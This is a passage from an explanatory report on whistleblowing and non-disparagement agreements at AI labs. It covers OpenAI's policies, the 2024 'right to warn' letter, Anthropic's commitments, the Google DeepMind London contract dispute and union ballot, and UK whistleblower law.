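Even a successful complaint would have protected only some warnings, because Rule 21F-17 covers reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law. A researcher who believed OpenAI had misled investors about its safety testing could use the rule, but one who only thought a model was dangerous would need another law or regulator.

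### What OpenAI told the senators

On 22 July five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman a U.S. Senate letter (2024) asking about OpenAI's safety work and its treatment of staff. They asked him to confirm that the company would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked whether it would remove any other provision that could penalise public critics, such as by excluding them from tender offers.

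Kwon replied on 31 July. He pledged that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones, against current or former employees, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024). On the second question, OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so. That did not answer the senators' question about tender offers.

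OpenAI avoided the senators' question and did not give former employees the assurance the senators had requested for them. This was strange, because OpenAI had already relaxed its tender rules in June and could have said so. Its lawyers may have wanted to keep some discretion over future sales, or they may have reused an earlier answer.

The next day Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who had obtained the whistleblowers' letter, sent his own questions. Grassley (2024) asked for copies of the revised agreements, the number of times employees had asked OpenAI for permission to give information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations. His spokesperson told The Washington Post that his staff had requested documents twice in July and had not received them.

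In response, Bourgeois said OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees". The word "all" was too broad, because Kwon had told the other senators a day earlier that mutual agreements were an exception.

### The policy on raising concerns

Bourgeois also cited OpenAI's whistleblower policy. In a published version dated October 2024, OpenAI (2024) promised not to punish anyone for raising concerns in good faith and allowed staff to give information and documents to government agencies. But the policy treated AI safety mainly as a matter of broken laws or company rules. Someone who objected to a lawful product launch had to raise it with the team responsible for the decision.

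The version that OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January 2026 is broader, covering any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. Staff can raise these concerns with the compliance team or through an anonymous reporting line. The compliance team reviews each concern with experts and may pass it to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It is meant to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, so the company may hear a concern properly and still go ahead.

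Staff may also go to outside authorities, including Congress and the California attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. The new wording no longer mentions giving documents to agencies. It also lists taking documents outside the company's computer systems as misconduct "unless protected by law". An employee who wants to show evidence to a regulator would probably need legal advice first.

Journalists are not among these outside authorities, and the policy lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct. According to an appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, for instance if the person has already reported the problem and nobody acted in time, or if the public faces imminent danger. The appendix also extends the policy's protections to former employees where EU law requires it. Elsewhere the policy applies to people who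 currently work for OpenAI or provide services to it.

### What confidentiality still prevents

The confidentiality agreements that employees signed when they joined still apply, so most former staff can now criticise OpenAI but can't support their criticism with unpublished test results or internal messages.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the new policy, it said that current and former employees were still forbidden to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. It justified this by saying that its technology is important to American national security. That is a good reason to keep model designs and security arrangements secret, but the policy forbids unauthorised disclosure of "confidential information", a much wider category. A report of a failed safety test might be confidential even if it contained nothing a competitor could use.

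OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 led to a dispute over this boundary. The company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). They also warned that other safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI rejected their account and defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

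Both accounts fit the wording of the January policy, which forbids retaliation for good-faith concerns but lists "mishandling restricted data" as misconduct. An employee could raise a genuine concern and also share restricted material to support it. Judging whether OpenAI acted fairly would require knowing what the researchers shared, with whom, and whether the company had treated similar breaches by other staff the same way.

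The three accused OpenAI in public, which would have been very costly for anyone who had signed the exit papers of early 2024. But outsiders still had little way to check the safety concerns behind the accusation. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), Nolan argued that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

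## What did the June 2024 "right to warn" letter ask for?

By the time the "right to warn" letter appeared on 4 June 2024, OpenAI had already said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers. The signatories went much further, asking all the leading AI companies to accept public warnings from their staff, including, as a last resort, warnings that revealed confidential information.

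### Who signed it

The thirteen signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* came mostly from OpenAI.

| Position in June 2024 | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employee | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employee | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employee | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employee | 1 | 0 |

The five named former OpenAI employees were Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. All four current OpenAI employees withheld their names. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation, according to the New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished.

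The two signatories from Google DeepMind were Ramana Kumar, who had left, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nobody signed as a current Anthropic employee. Nanda was the only person to sign by name while working for one of the companies the letter addressed. In a post reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at either employer. He signed partly to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI. Nanda had therefore publicly opposed bans on risk-related criticism more than two years before DeepMind colleagues in London challenged their own contracts. He stayed at the lab and runs a team that studies how AI models work internally, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies.

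Three senior scientists endorsed the letter: Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Their endorsements gave the letter weight, but it made no particular accusation for them to vouch for. Mowshowitz pointed out that the OpenAI signatories were a small share of everyone who had worked there, so the letter is weak evidence of what staff in general believed.

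### Why the signatories thought the law was not enough

The signatories argued that staff had to be free to warn the public because the labs knew far more about the risks than they were required to disclose. They considered whistleblower law insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated."

In 2024 no general American law required labs to safety-test new models. An employee who reported, for example, that a lab had cut testing from six weeks to one to beat a rival would usually have been reporting something lawful. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who represented Kokotajlo's group without charge, told the New York Times that employees were "an important line of safety defence" that would fail if they could not speak without punishment.

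Hilton applied the argument to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing and limiting dangerous models. He thought the framework was thorough but worried that commercial pressure would leave the teams responsible for it too little time. An employee who saw OpenAI break one of these voluntary commitments might only be able to report it to OpenAI itself.

The SEC's whistleblower rule filled only part of this gap, because it covers violations of securities law and not dangerous products as such.

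The signatories also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would restrain the labs. They didn't name any, but OpenAI's board, which was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit, had dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. The signatories argued that staff warnings were necessary "so long as there is no effective government oversight". Kokotajlo separately called for regulation.

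Outsiders had little evidence for judging how urgent these concerns were. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in Kokotajlo's newspaper interview. He said he had been told that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4, but Microsoft denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Platformer noted that confidentiality might explain why the public accusations were so thin. That is plausible, but the accusers may also have had little to reveal, and readers could not tell which explanation was right.

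### The four principles

A company that accepted the first principle would stop writing bans on risk-related criticism into its agreements and would not enforce existing ones. It would also promise not to punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" is broader than "cancelling" and would probably cover shutting a critic out of a tender offer, which OpenAI's May 2024 promises had not ruled out.

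The signatories did not define "risk-related", but they probably meant it broadly, because the dangers they listed range from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction. Even so, a company could accept the principle and still forbid former staff to criticise its pay or its managers. None of the four principles would abolish confidentiality agreements. The signatories therefore asked for less than The New York Times reported, which was an end to non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements at AI companies.

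Under the second principle, a company would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to report concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An ordinary company hotline would not be enough. OpenAI opened an Integrity Line for anonymous reports in April 2024, but its own compliance, legal, security and employee relations teams handled reports of violations and shared only some of them with a board committee. To satisfy the letter, a lab would need a system whose anonymity staff could check for themselves and an outside body they could contact directly. Even in a well-designed system, it would be hard to protect the identity of someone who reported a problem that only three people knew about.

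Leopold Aschenbrenner's experience as a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team suggests why someone might want anonymity even when writing to the board. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarised, he sent the board a memo about weak security after a serious incident, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning for it. When OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him that the memo was why it was dismissing him rather than warning him again. Its main official reason was that he had leaked a planning document to outside researchers. He said he had first removed the confidential parts. OpenAI later denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but if he had been able to send the memo anonymously, the company would not have known whom to warn.

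The third principle is that companies should "support a culture of open criticism" and let staff raise risk-related concerns with the public, as well as with the bodies named in the second. This would help current lab employees, who may worry more about their next promotion than about a clause in their exit papers. Companies could still require appropriate protection for trade secrets and other intellectual property.

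The effect of the third principle depends on how one reads that exception. A researcher who wanted to reveal that the safety team had asked for six more weeks could argue that such a request is not intellectual property. But the fourth principle deals with confidential information separately, so the signatories probably meant the third to cover opinions and general concerns. Mowshowitz thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, although he doubted that companies would manage the third.

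Under the fourth principle, a company would not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories attached the conditions that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first.

An employee might discover that a lab has released a model without testing whether it can help people build biological weapons. If the lab had an adequate process for reporting the problem, the employee would use it and wait for an answer. If the board and the outside body did nothing, or if the lab had no adequate process, the employee could publish what the public needed to understand the danger, and the lab could not fire or sue them for it.

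That last case mattered most in practice because, by June 2024, no leading lab had publicly announced a process that met all the requirements of the second principle. A company that accepted the fourth principle then would have let its staff go straight to the public.

### The dispute over confidential information

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, told the signatories that they were making "a serious error". He supported some form of whistleblower protection and thought public discussion of AI risk was essential. But he said disclosing a frontier lab's confidential information could be dangerous even with good motives, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose it on their own judgment.

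In the biological weapons example, the employee might publish details that help someone misuse the model while trying to prove that the lab had skipped an important test. Information about how a lab trains or secures its models could also help a rival company or a hostile government. Publishing such information can't be undone, whereas a court can compensate an employee for wrongful dismissal.

The signatories asked for less than "carte blanche". The information had to concern risk, staff were not to reveal more than necessary, and they had to try an adequate internal process first if there was one. But the letter names no one to decide whether these conditions are met, so in practice the employee would judge whether the process was adequate, whether it had failed and how much to reveal, perhaps while knowing only part of the story. The letter also omits a common condition for protection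 under whistleblower law, that the person reasonably believed what they reported. Adding it would let a company discipline someone for a reckless leak and make the principle easier to defend.

Saunders and Ziegler defended the fourth principle as a way to make companies build reporting channels that staff would use. Without some consequence, a lab could promise a channel and never finish it, or open one and ignore the reports. Under the letter's terms, a company could prevent staff from going straight to the press by setting up a good process. This seems to me the best argument for the principle, though it works only if the company and its staff can agree on what counts as an adequate process.

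Achiam also worried about trust inside the labs. He argued that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers might later disclose what they had heard. Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that colleagues had invited her to launch discussions, knowing her ethical concerns might delay or stop the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can welcome internal objections, but it doesn't quite answer Achiam's worry about people taking confidential information outside.

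Achiam also said that lab staff had always been free to discuss AI risk in public as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. That may have been true of many people while they worked at OpenAI, but its exit papers barred those who signed them from criticizing the company, even if they revealed no secrets.

Mowshowitz took a middle position. He rejected the claim that the fourth principle gave staff carte blanche, but thought it would do more harm than good as written, partly because he did not believe any company's promise not to retaliate. He wrote that in an extreme case employees should break the rules and accept the consequences. But he thought it highly reasonable to ask that people who raise the alarm at least not face lawsuits or blacklisting.

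His distinction suggests a narrower fourth principle. A company could keep the right to dismiss someone who discloses confidential information, since it can hardly go on sharing secrets with a person it no longer trusts, but give up the right to sue them for damages or touch their vested equity. The risk of dismissal would still discourage careless leaks, but employees would not face financial ruin for a justified warning. However, losing a job can be ruinous too, especially for someone whose visa depends on it.

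### How the companies responded

OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the principles when the letter appeared. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including the anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment to the New York Times.

OpenAI later moved towards the first two principles. It had already released most former staff from their non-disparagement promises, and its January 2026 policy widened the range of safety concerns that staff could report anonymously. OpenAI said its hotline gave it no access to the technical data that might identify a reporter. But reports still go through its compliance team before reaching the board, and the policy gives staff no independent expert organisation to report to. OpenAI has not accepted the fourth principle, since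 its confidentiality agreements remain in force.

In response, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the forum LessWrong in the summer of 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He also said some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signatories could mention them. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden them to mention it. McCandlish then clarified that he did not deny such agreements had existed, and said everyone was now free to disclose having signed one. Like OpenAI, Anthropic kept its mutual non-disparagement agreements in force.

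Anthropic has since put much of the first principle into its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the July 2026 version, the company promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. If it does offer an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the person who signs may still raise those concerns and may tell people that the clause exists. The signatories of the 2024 letter had not asked for the right to disclose the clause, but it solves a problem that OpenAI's exit papers had created, because outsiders can now ask former Anthropic staff whether a contract limits what they say.

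Anthropic also lets staff report possible breaches of its scaling policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Staff can choose who receives a report, including an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy, and they can take complaints about that officer to a board member. For those complaints, staff have a more direct route to the board than OpenAI's process gives them. The AIWI described Anthropic's published reporting rules as partial because they cover only breaches of the scaling policy. An employee who thought the policy itself was too weak would have no breach to report. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists a general forum where staff can share safety concerns, but the forum is not an anonymous line to the board or an outside body.

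Staff may not be able to enforce any of these promises in court. The AIWI warns that company policies usually create no legal rights unless they say so, and that American technology companies typically reserve broad freedom to dismiss people. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that in more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, the person bringing the case had reported problems internally. This shows that using an internal channel doesn't guarantee safety. It doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going outside, because most people probably complain to their employer first.

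According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, which they argued could expose trade secrets. Achiam had raised a similar objection to the fourth principle, which no leading lab has publicly adopted.

Google DeepMind has disclosed much less about its position. In July 2025 Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German association that supports whistleblowers, joined a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It reported that OpenAI was the only frontier lab to have published its policy, and named Google DeepMind and Anthropic among those that had not. That November, in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Anthropic confirmed that its policy was not public. It later published the rules on breaches of its scaling policy. DeepMind had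 not met even the first principle for many London employees, whose existing contracts still contained the lifelong ban on criticism in autumn 2026.

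## What happened at Google DeepMind in London in autumn 2026?

Staff at Google DeepMind first objected to Google's military work. Their contracts became an issue in October 2026, when Sofia Liguori resigned over that work and broke her non-disparagement clause by publicly explaining why.

### The agreement with the Pentagon

In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped from its ethics guidelines a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons development. Some London staff responded by trying to form a union, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. One employee recalled that the company made "a big deal about the principles, the red lines" when they joined.

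By April 2026 Google was negotiating with the US Department of Defense over classified work. Hundreds of Google's AI researchers signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), published on 27 April, quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". Breese counts more than 600 signatories. Within days, Google signed an agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting.

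Accounts of the agreement's limits conflict. TechBriefly (2026), relaying The Information, reported that the Pentagon's deals with Google and other AI companies rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human involvement. Jenn Crider, a Google spokeswoman, said the company remained committed to similar limits, which she called a "consensus". But Alex Turner, a researcher who left over the agreement, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google handed over its AI with no restrictions against "killer robots or mass AI spying".

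Turner also calls Google's contract restrictions weaker than OpenAI's, which implies that there are some. Most likely, the contract mentions limits that he thinks would not stop anything. "Appropriate" is a vague word, and a limit is hard to enforce if the company can't see how the military uses its models. Liguori complained about this lack of visibility in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), saying that companies were "giving away any monitoring power" along with the technology.

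Before Google signed, Turner sent Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, a proposal for alternative terms the company could offer. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says they did nothing with it and that senior managers kept insisting Google would not sign. Turner's account is only one side, but it suggests that a well-placed researcher could get an objection to the top of the company without changing the outcome.

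A former employee who explained in public why the contract's limits were weak would be criticising Google, and many London staff had promised never to do that.

### Liguori's resignation

Liguori, who is 32 and trained in theoretical physics, joined DeepMind in May 2023. She worked on routing electricity through the grid more efficiently, in a team that looks for socially useful applications of AI. Breese reports that Liguori knew nothing at the time about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli state.

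She learned more about the project while on maternity leave during the war in Gaza, and came to believe that her employer was complicit in a genocide. Google has said that its work with Israel is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks, but training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israel's defence ministry had access to Google's full range of cloud AI tools. The contract also forbids the two companies from denying service to particular parts of the Israeli government, so Google would have had trouble cutting off the military.

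Liguori spent months trying to change this from inside the company. When she returned to work in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues, urging them to act. She asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about the project in internal channels. By her account, the company deleted the articles that contained the word "genocide", citing a ban on "aggressive language". In April 2026 she signed the letter to Pichai.

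Biddle reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using a mixture of sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October. In a farewell letter, which she also put online, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected the company's technology to do more good than harm. Besides objecting to the military contracts, she thought that racing to deploy AI agents, systems that act on their own, was "a terrible idea" in present conditions.

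Steinhorn describes a narrower concern, that the contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. The two accounts are compatible. Better contract terms might have met the concern about oversight, but they would not have satisfied someone who thought, as Liguori told Ette Media, that "basically no good can be done" at Google.

Liguori knew about the clause when she gave her interviews, but she told Ette Media that speaking was worth the legal risk and encouraged others to do the same. She argued that people in her position often imagine tighter limits than they really face. That may be good advice about Google, which had obvious reasons not to sue a new mother for opposing a war, but it is less reliable for someone with a less striking complaint and no press coverage.

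She also shared the employment contract, according to Steinhorn. Sharing it probably did as much as her criticism to start the dispute, because it showed colleagues what to look for in their own paperwork.

### What the clause covers

The clause quickly attracted attention. On 21 October, the day after Liguori resigned, the machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch wrote on X that their contracts made staff afraid to speak about AI safety and military uses. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that two DeepMind researchers resigned that month over military work. Their departures led UK colleagues to check their contracts, and some found the same lifelong ban.

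On 3 November The Washington Post published the first detailed report of the staff protest. According to International Business Times, the Post's reporters had reviewed one employment contract and interviewed two current employees. Most later articles repeat that account, so the number of articles makes the evidence look broader than it is. Liguori's disclosure of the contract independently supports the account, and Google has not denied that the clause exists.

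News reports paraphrase the clause slightly differently. International Business Times reports that the contracts bar people from criticising Google even after they leave, while Steinhorn describes a lifelong ban on sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. The difference could matter to a former researcher who wanted to criticise a Google cloud contract that DeepMind had no part in. The paraphrases also don't establish whether the clause covers true statements of fact as well as opinions, or makes an exception for reporting wrongdoing.

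The reports also differ on who is bound. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* treats the ban as applying to all DeepMind staff, whereas International Business Times says that some London employees have it in their contracts. International Business Times is probably right, since staff had to check whether they had signed the clause.

Google has not published the number of people the clause binds. The size of DeepMind's London workforce, 1,000 to 1,200 according to the union reports, is a poor estimate of that number. Some current employees may never have signed the clause, and an unknown number of former employees signed it and remain bound for life.

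### What the staff asked for

After the resignations, employees organised an internal discussion about the clause, and dozens took part. Some compared the clause to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, according to Wilkins. Dozens is a small fraction of the London office, but joining took some courage because colleagues and possibly managers could see the discussion. The two employees who described the discussion to The Washington Post asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

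The employees wanted Google to remove the clause from existing contracts as well as new ones. They argued in International Business Times that verbal assurances from executives still left them unsure whether they may speak in public. They also said the restriction discourages public discussion while AI is changing very quickly.

These employees talked mainly about the risks of AI in general, while Liguori had resigned over its use in war. The clause affected them all in the same way, which probably helped the protest spread. A researcher who disagreed with Liguori about Gaza could still want the freedom to say that Google had released a model too early.

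One employee, quoted by The A.V. Club, also argued that the clause was objectionable even if Google could never enforce it in court: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." This goes too far as a claim about Google's motives, because companies often copy old terms into new contracts without much thought, and the lawyers who wrote this clause may have believed that a court would uphold it.

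The argument becomes stronger once Google has said that it will not enforce the clause against people who leave. Habit then no longer explains why the clause is still there, and Google has given up its main legal use. Its remaining effect is on people who have not heard the assurance or do not trust it. Google may not want that effect, but could end it by deleting the clause.

### What Google conceded

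Breese reports that by early November a Google executive had told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. This covered Liguori, who had already left and spoken out.

The assurance applied only to former employees, so it did not help current DeepMind staff who wanted to give interviews under their own names. It is unclear what would happen to an employee who criticised the company a month before resigning. The executive was speaking to current staff, so people who had left years earlier would have learned of the change from the news, unless Google wrote to them.

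Google has also changed the contracts it offers to new employees, though reports disagree about how far it had got. International Business Times wrote that the company had already changed the terms, while The A.V. Club wrote that it had begun to remove the ban. According to International Business Times UK, new hires would "no longer face post-employment restrictions". This probably means that they can criticise the company after they leave as long as they reveal no secrets, since Google is very unlikely to have meant to free them from confidentiality too. They may still have to avoid public criticism while they work there.

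Google had not changed existing contracts when these reports appeared on 5 November. A researcher who joined in 2023 would therefore still have a lifelong non-disparagement clause, while a teammate who joined in late 2026 would not.

This made the old clause difficult to defend. If Google needed the ban to protect its reputation, it would need it for new researchers as much as for existing ones. Updating hundreds of contracts takes longer than changing a template, so a delay of a few weeks proves little. But employees would be unlikely to object to losing a restriction, and Google could have started by telling them in writing that it was waiving the clause.

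A spokesperson also told The Washington Post that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". This is partly true, though a company can listen to an objection and still reject it. Hundreds of staff could write to Pichai, and Hassabis read Turner's proposal or at least passed it on.

However, the refused meeting and deleted posts that Liguori describes don't sound much like open dialogue. Google might reply that it was policing the tone of workplace discussion, not the subject, but "genocide" was the central word in her argument, and she could not easily make her case without it. Even open internal discussion would not address the employees' main complaint, which was that the public needed to hear from them.

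Liguori deserves much, though perhaps not all, of the credit for the concessions. She had made the clause a public embarrassment, and the executive's assurance came about two weeks after she resigned. The reason for the new contracts is less clear, because the reports give no date for the change and Google may already have been planning it.

In the latest report, published on 1 December, Steinhorn wrote that the company was looking to amend the old contracts retroactively because of Liguori's campaign. Her article draws on interviews with Liguori and two anonymous employees who support the union. It quotes nobody from Google, and the company is not known to have confirmed the plan publicly. The report is plausible, since Google had already dropped the ban for new hires, but it does not show that anyone has received a new contract. Liguori also told Steinhorn that she had found no equally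 restrictive clause at any other leading lab, which may have added to the pressure.

If Google amends the contracts, it would need to release former employees from the old promise separately, because they no longer have an employment contract to update. Otherwise they would still depend on the executive's assurance.

### The union ballot

The union campaign began before the dispute over the clause and has wider aims. Liguori took part in it before she resigned. In April 2026 staff held their own vote on joining the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, two large British unions. Reports of the coming Pentagon deal prompted the vote, according to TechBriefly, and workers said the US government was "not a responsible partner".

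In early May the unions asked Google to recognise them voluntarily, which would have let them negotiate on behalf of around 1,000 staff. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". Google apparently meant that there had been no formal ballot of everyone eligible. The employees' own vote showed that the unions had a group of committed supporters, but not what most of their colleagues wanted.

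Google refused the request on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that this gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could agree to extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force an employer to recognise a union.

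The talks failed. Bot Mutiny relays that John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had sent personnel staff who treated the meetings as a "box-ticking exercise". Google's spokesperson, Tom Hewett, replied that the company had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides of the question. On 12 November the unions applied to the committee for confirmation that they had enough support for a ballot.

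Ten days earlier, Google had agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, including those in King's Cross, where DeepMind is based. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, linked this to a new law giving unions a right to enter workplaces. The decision is therefore weak evidence that Google had become friendlier to the campaign at DeepMind.

The organisers want several things that unions rarely negotiate over:

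- They want a right for employees to refuse work on ethical grounds, for example on technology that could help a government to kill civilians indiscriminately or to carry out surveillance.
- They want an independent body to oversee the company's ethics, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*.
- They intend to demand that Google withdraw from its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries.

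No published list of aims includes removing the non-disparagement clause, although the organisers' wish for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed" could easily cover it. The organisers also hope staff at other labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, will copy their approach in Britain.

Management's main answer is that a union could not bargain over most of this. When DeepMind refused voluntary recognition, it described the request as one to negotiate on "pay, hours and holiday", in a statement reproduced in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn reports that the company now argues staff may negotiate only over such matters, not over which contracts or technologies they work on. The employees she interviewed said managers had earlier tried to discourage them by claiming that unions were undemocratic.

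The legal argument is strong. When the committee forces a British employer to recognise a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to add other subjects. Winning the ballot would therefore not oblige Google to discuss its military contracts or the non-disparagement clause.

The organisers are probably relying mainly on Google finding them hard to ignore. DeepMind's researchers are difficult to replace, and Steinhorn reports that the company worries about losing them. Liguori said that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that the labs could not withstand strikes, but added that nobody was close to calling one. Whatever the legal scope of bargaining, this kind of pressure depends on large numbers of well-paid people being willing to risk something over an ethical question, and the April vote did not test whether they are.

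The ballot would be a better test. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that it would come soon and cover 1,200 London employees, whereas Bot Mutiny says about 1,000 people in product-focused roles. The unions need more votes in favour than against, according to Steinhorn, and the organisers hope that over half of the office will take part. At that turnout, the unions could win recognition with just over 300 votes, but management could still say that most of the office had not voted for a union.

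By early December, the committee had not publicly announced whether the unions had enough support for a ballot. Staff expected the vote in the coming months.

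## Could Google enforce the clause in Britain, and does it deter staff if not?

Google could not use the clause to block every public warning, because British law overrides such clauses for some reports of wrongdoing or danger. It does not protect other criticism in this way, and a court might enforce the clause against a former researcher. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report, said it was unclear whether Google could lawfully use the clause against its staff. Much depends on the clause's wording, which Google has not published.

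### When the law overrides a silence clause

Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* makes a term in an agreement between a worker and an employer void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. The rule covers employment contracts, confidentiality agreements and settlements. It voids the non-disparagement clause only to the extent that the clause would prevent a protected disclosure, and leaves the rest standing.

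To count as a protected disclosure, a statement has to concern certain subjects and reach a suitable person under the right conditions. Section 43B sets out the subjects. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show at least one of these things, in the past, present or likely future:

- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
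- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to someone's health or safety
- sexual harassment
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of the above

The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list of protected disclosures on 6 April 2026, but this does not help a researcher worried about AI. The health and safety category is much more useful to them because it does not require anyone to have broken a law. British law therefore partly addresses the "right to warn" letter's complaint that whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity.

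The Act covers the risks in that letter only partly, though. Some of them, such as misinformation and deeper inequality, don't obviously endanger anyone's health or safety. Catastrophic risks raise a different problem, because the Act's test is whether someone's safety "is likely to be endangered". A researcher could argue that a 5% chance of disaster already endangers people, but a tribunal more used to unsafe machinery and understaffed hospitals might want a more concrete hazard.

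The conditions become stricter as the information travels further from the employer.

| Who receives the information | What the worker needs besides a qualifying subject |
|---|---|
| The employer (section 43C) | Nothing more |
| A lawyer giving them advice (section 43D) | Nothing more |
| A regulator that the government has named for the subject, called a "prescribed person" (section 43F) | A reasonable belief that the matter is within the regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true |
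| The press or public, in ordinary cases (section 43G) | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no motive of personal gain, one of three specific grounds for going outside, and a decision that was reasonable in all the circumstances |
| The press or public, in exceptionally serious cases (section 43H) | The same conditions, except that the seriousness of the problem replaces the three grounds |

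The three grounds in section 43G mostly concern what happened, or would have happened, inside the company. A worker may go to the press if they have already reported substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed regulator, or if they reasonably believe the employer would punish them for doing so. The third ground applies where no regulator covers the subject and the worker reasonably believes the employer would probably hide or destroy the evidence.

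That last ground may matter at AI labs. Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework* reported that the technology sector had no specific prescribed person and that people struggled to work out whom to contact. A general regulator may still cover a particular problem, as the Information Commissioner does for misuse of personal data. But a researcher with a broader concern about a dangerous model may have no official body to take it to, which removes the easiest outside route and slightly strengthens the case for going to the press.

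Protect's *43J*, a guide from the British whistleblowing charity, calls the section an important protection but "not a magic bullet", because it is generally much harder to qualify for protection after speaking to the media. In *Disclosure of Information*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Dearden (2026) acknowledged that the wider whistleblowing framework "may not be operating as effectively as it should". The government had so far committed only to exploring reform.

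### Protection after leaving

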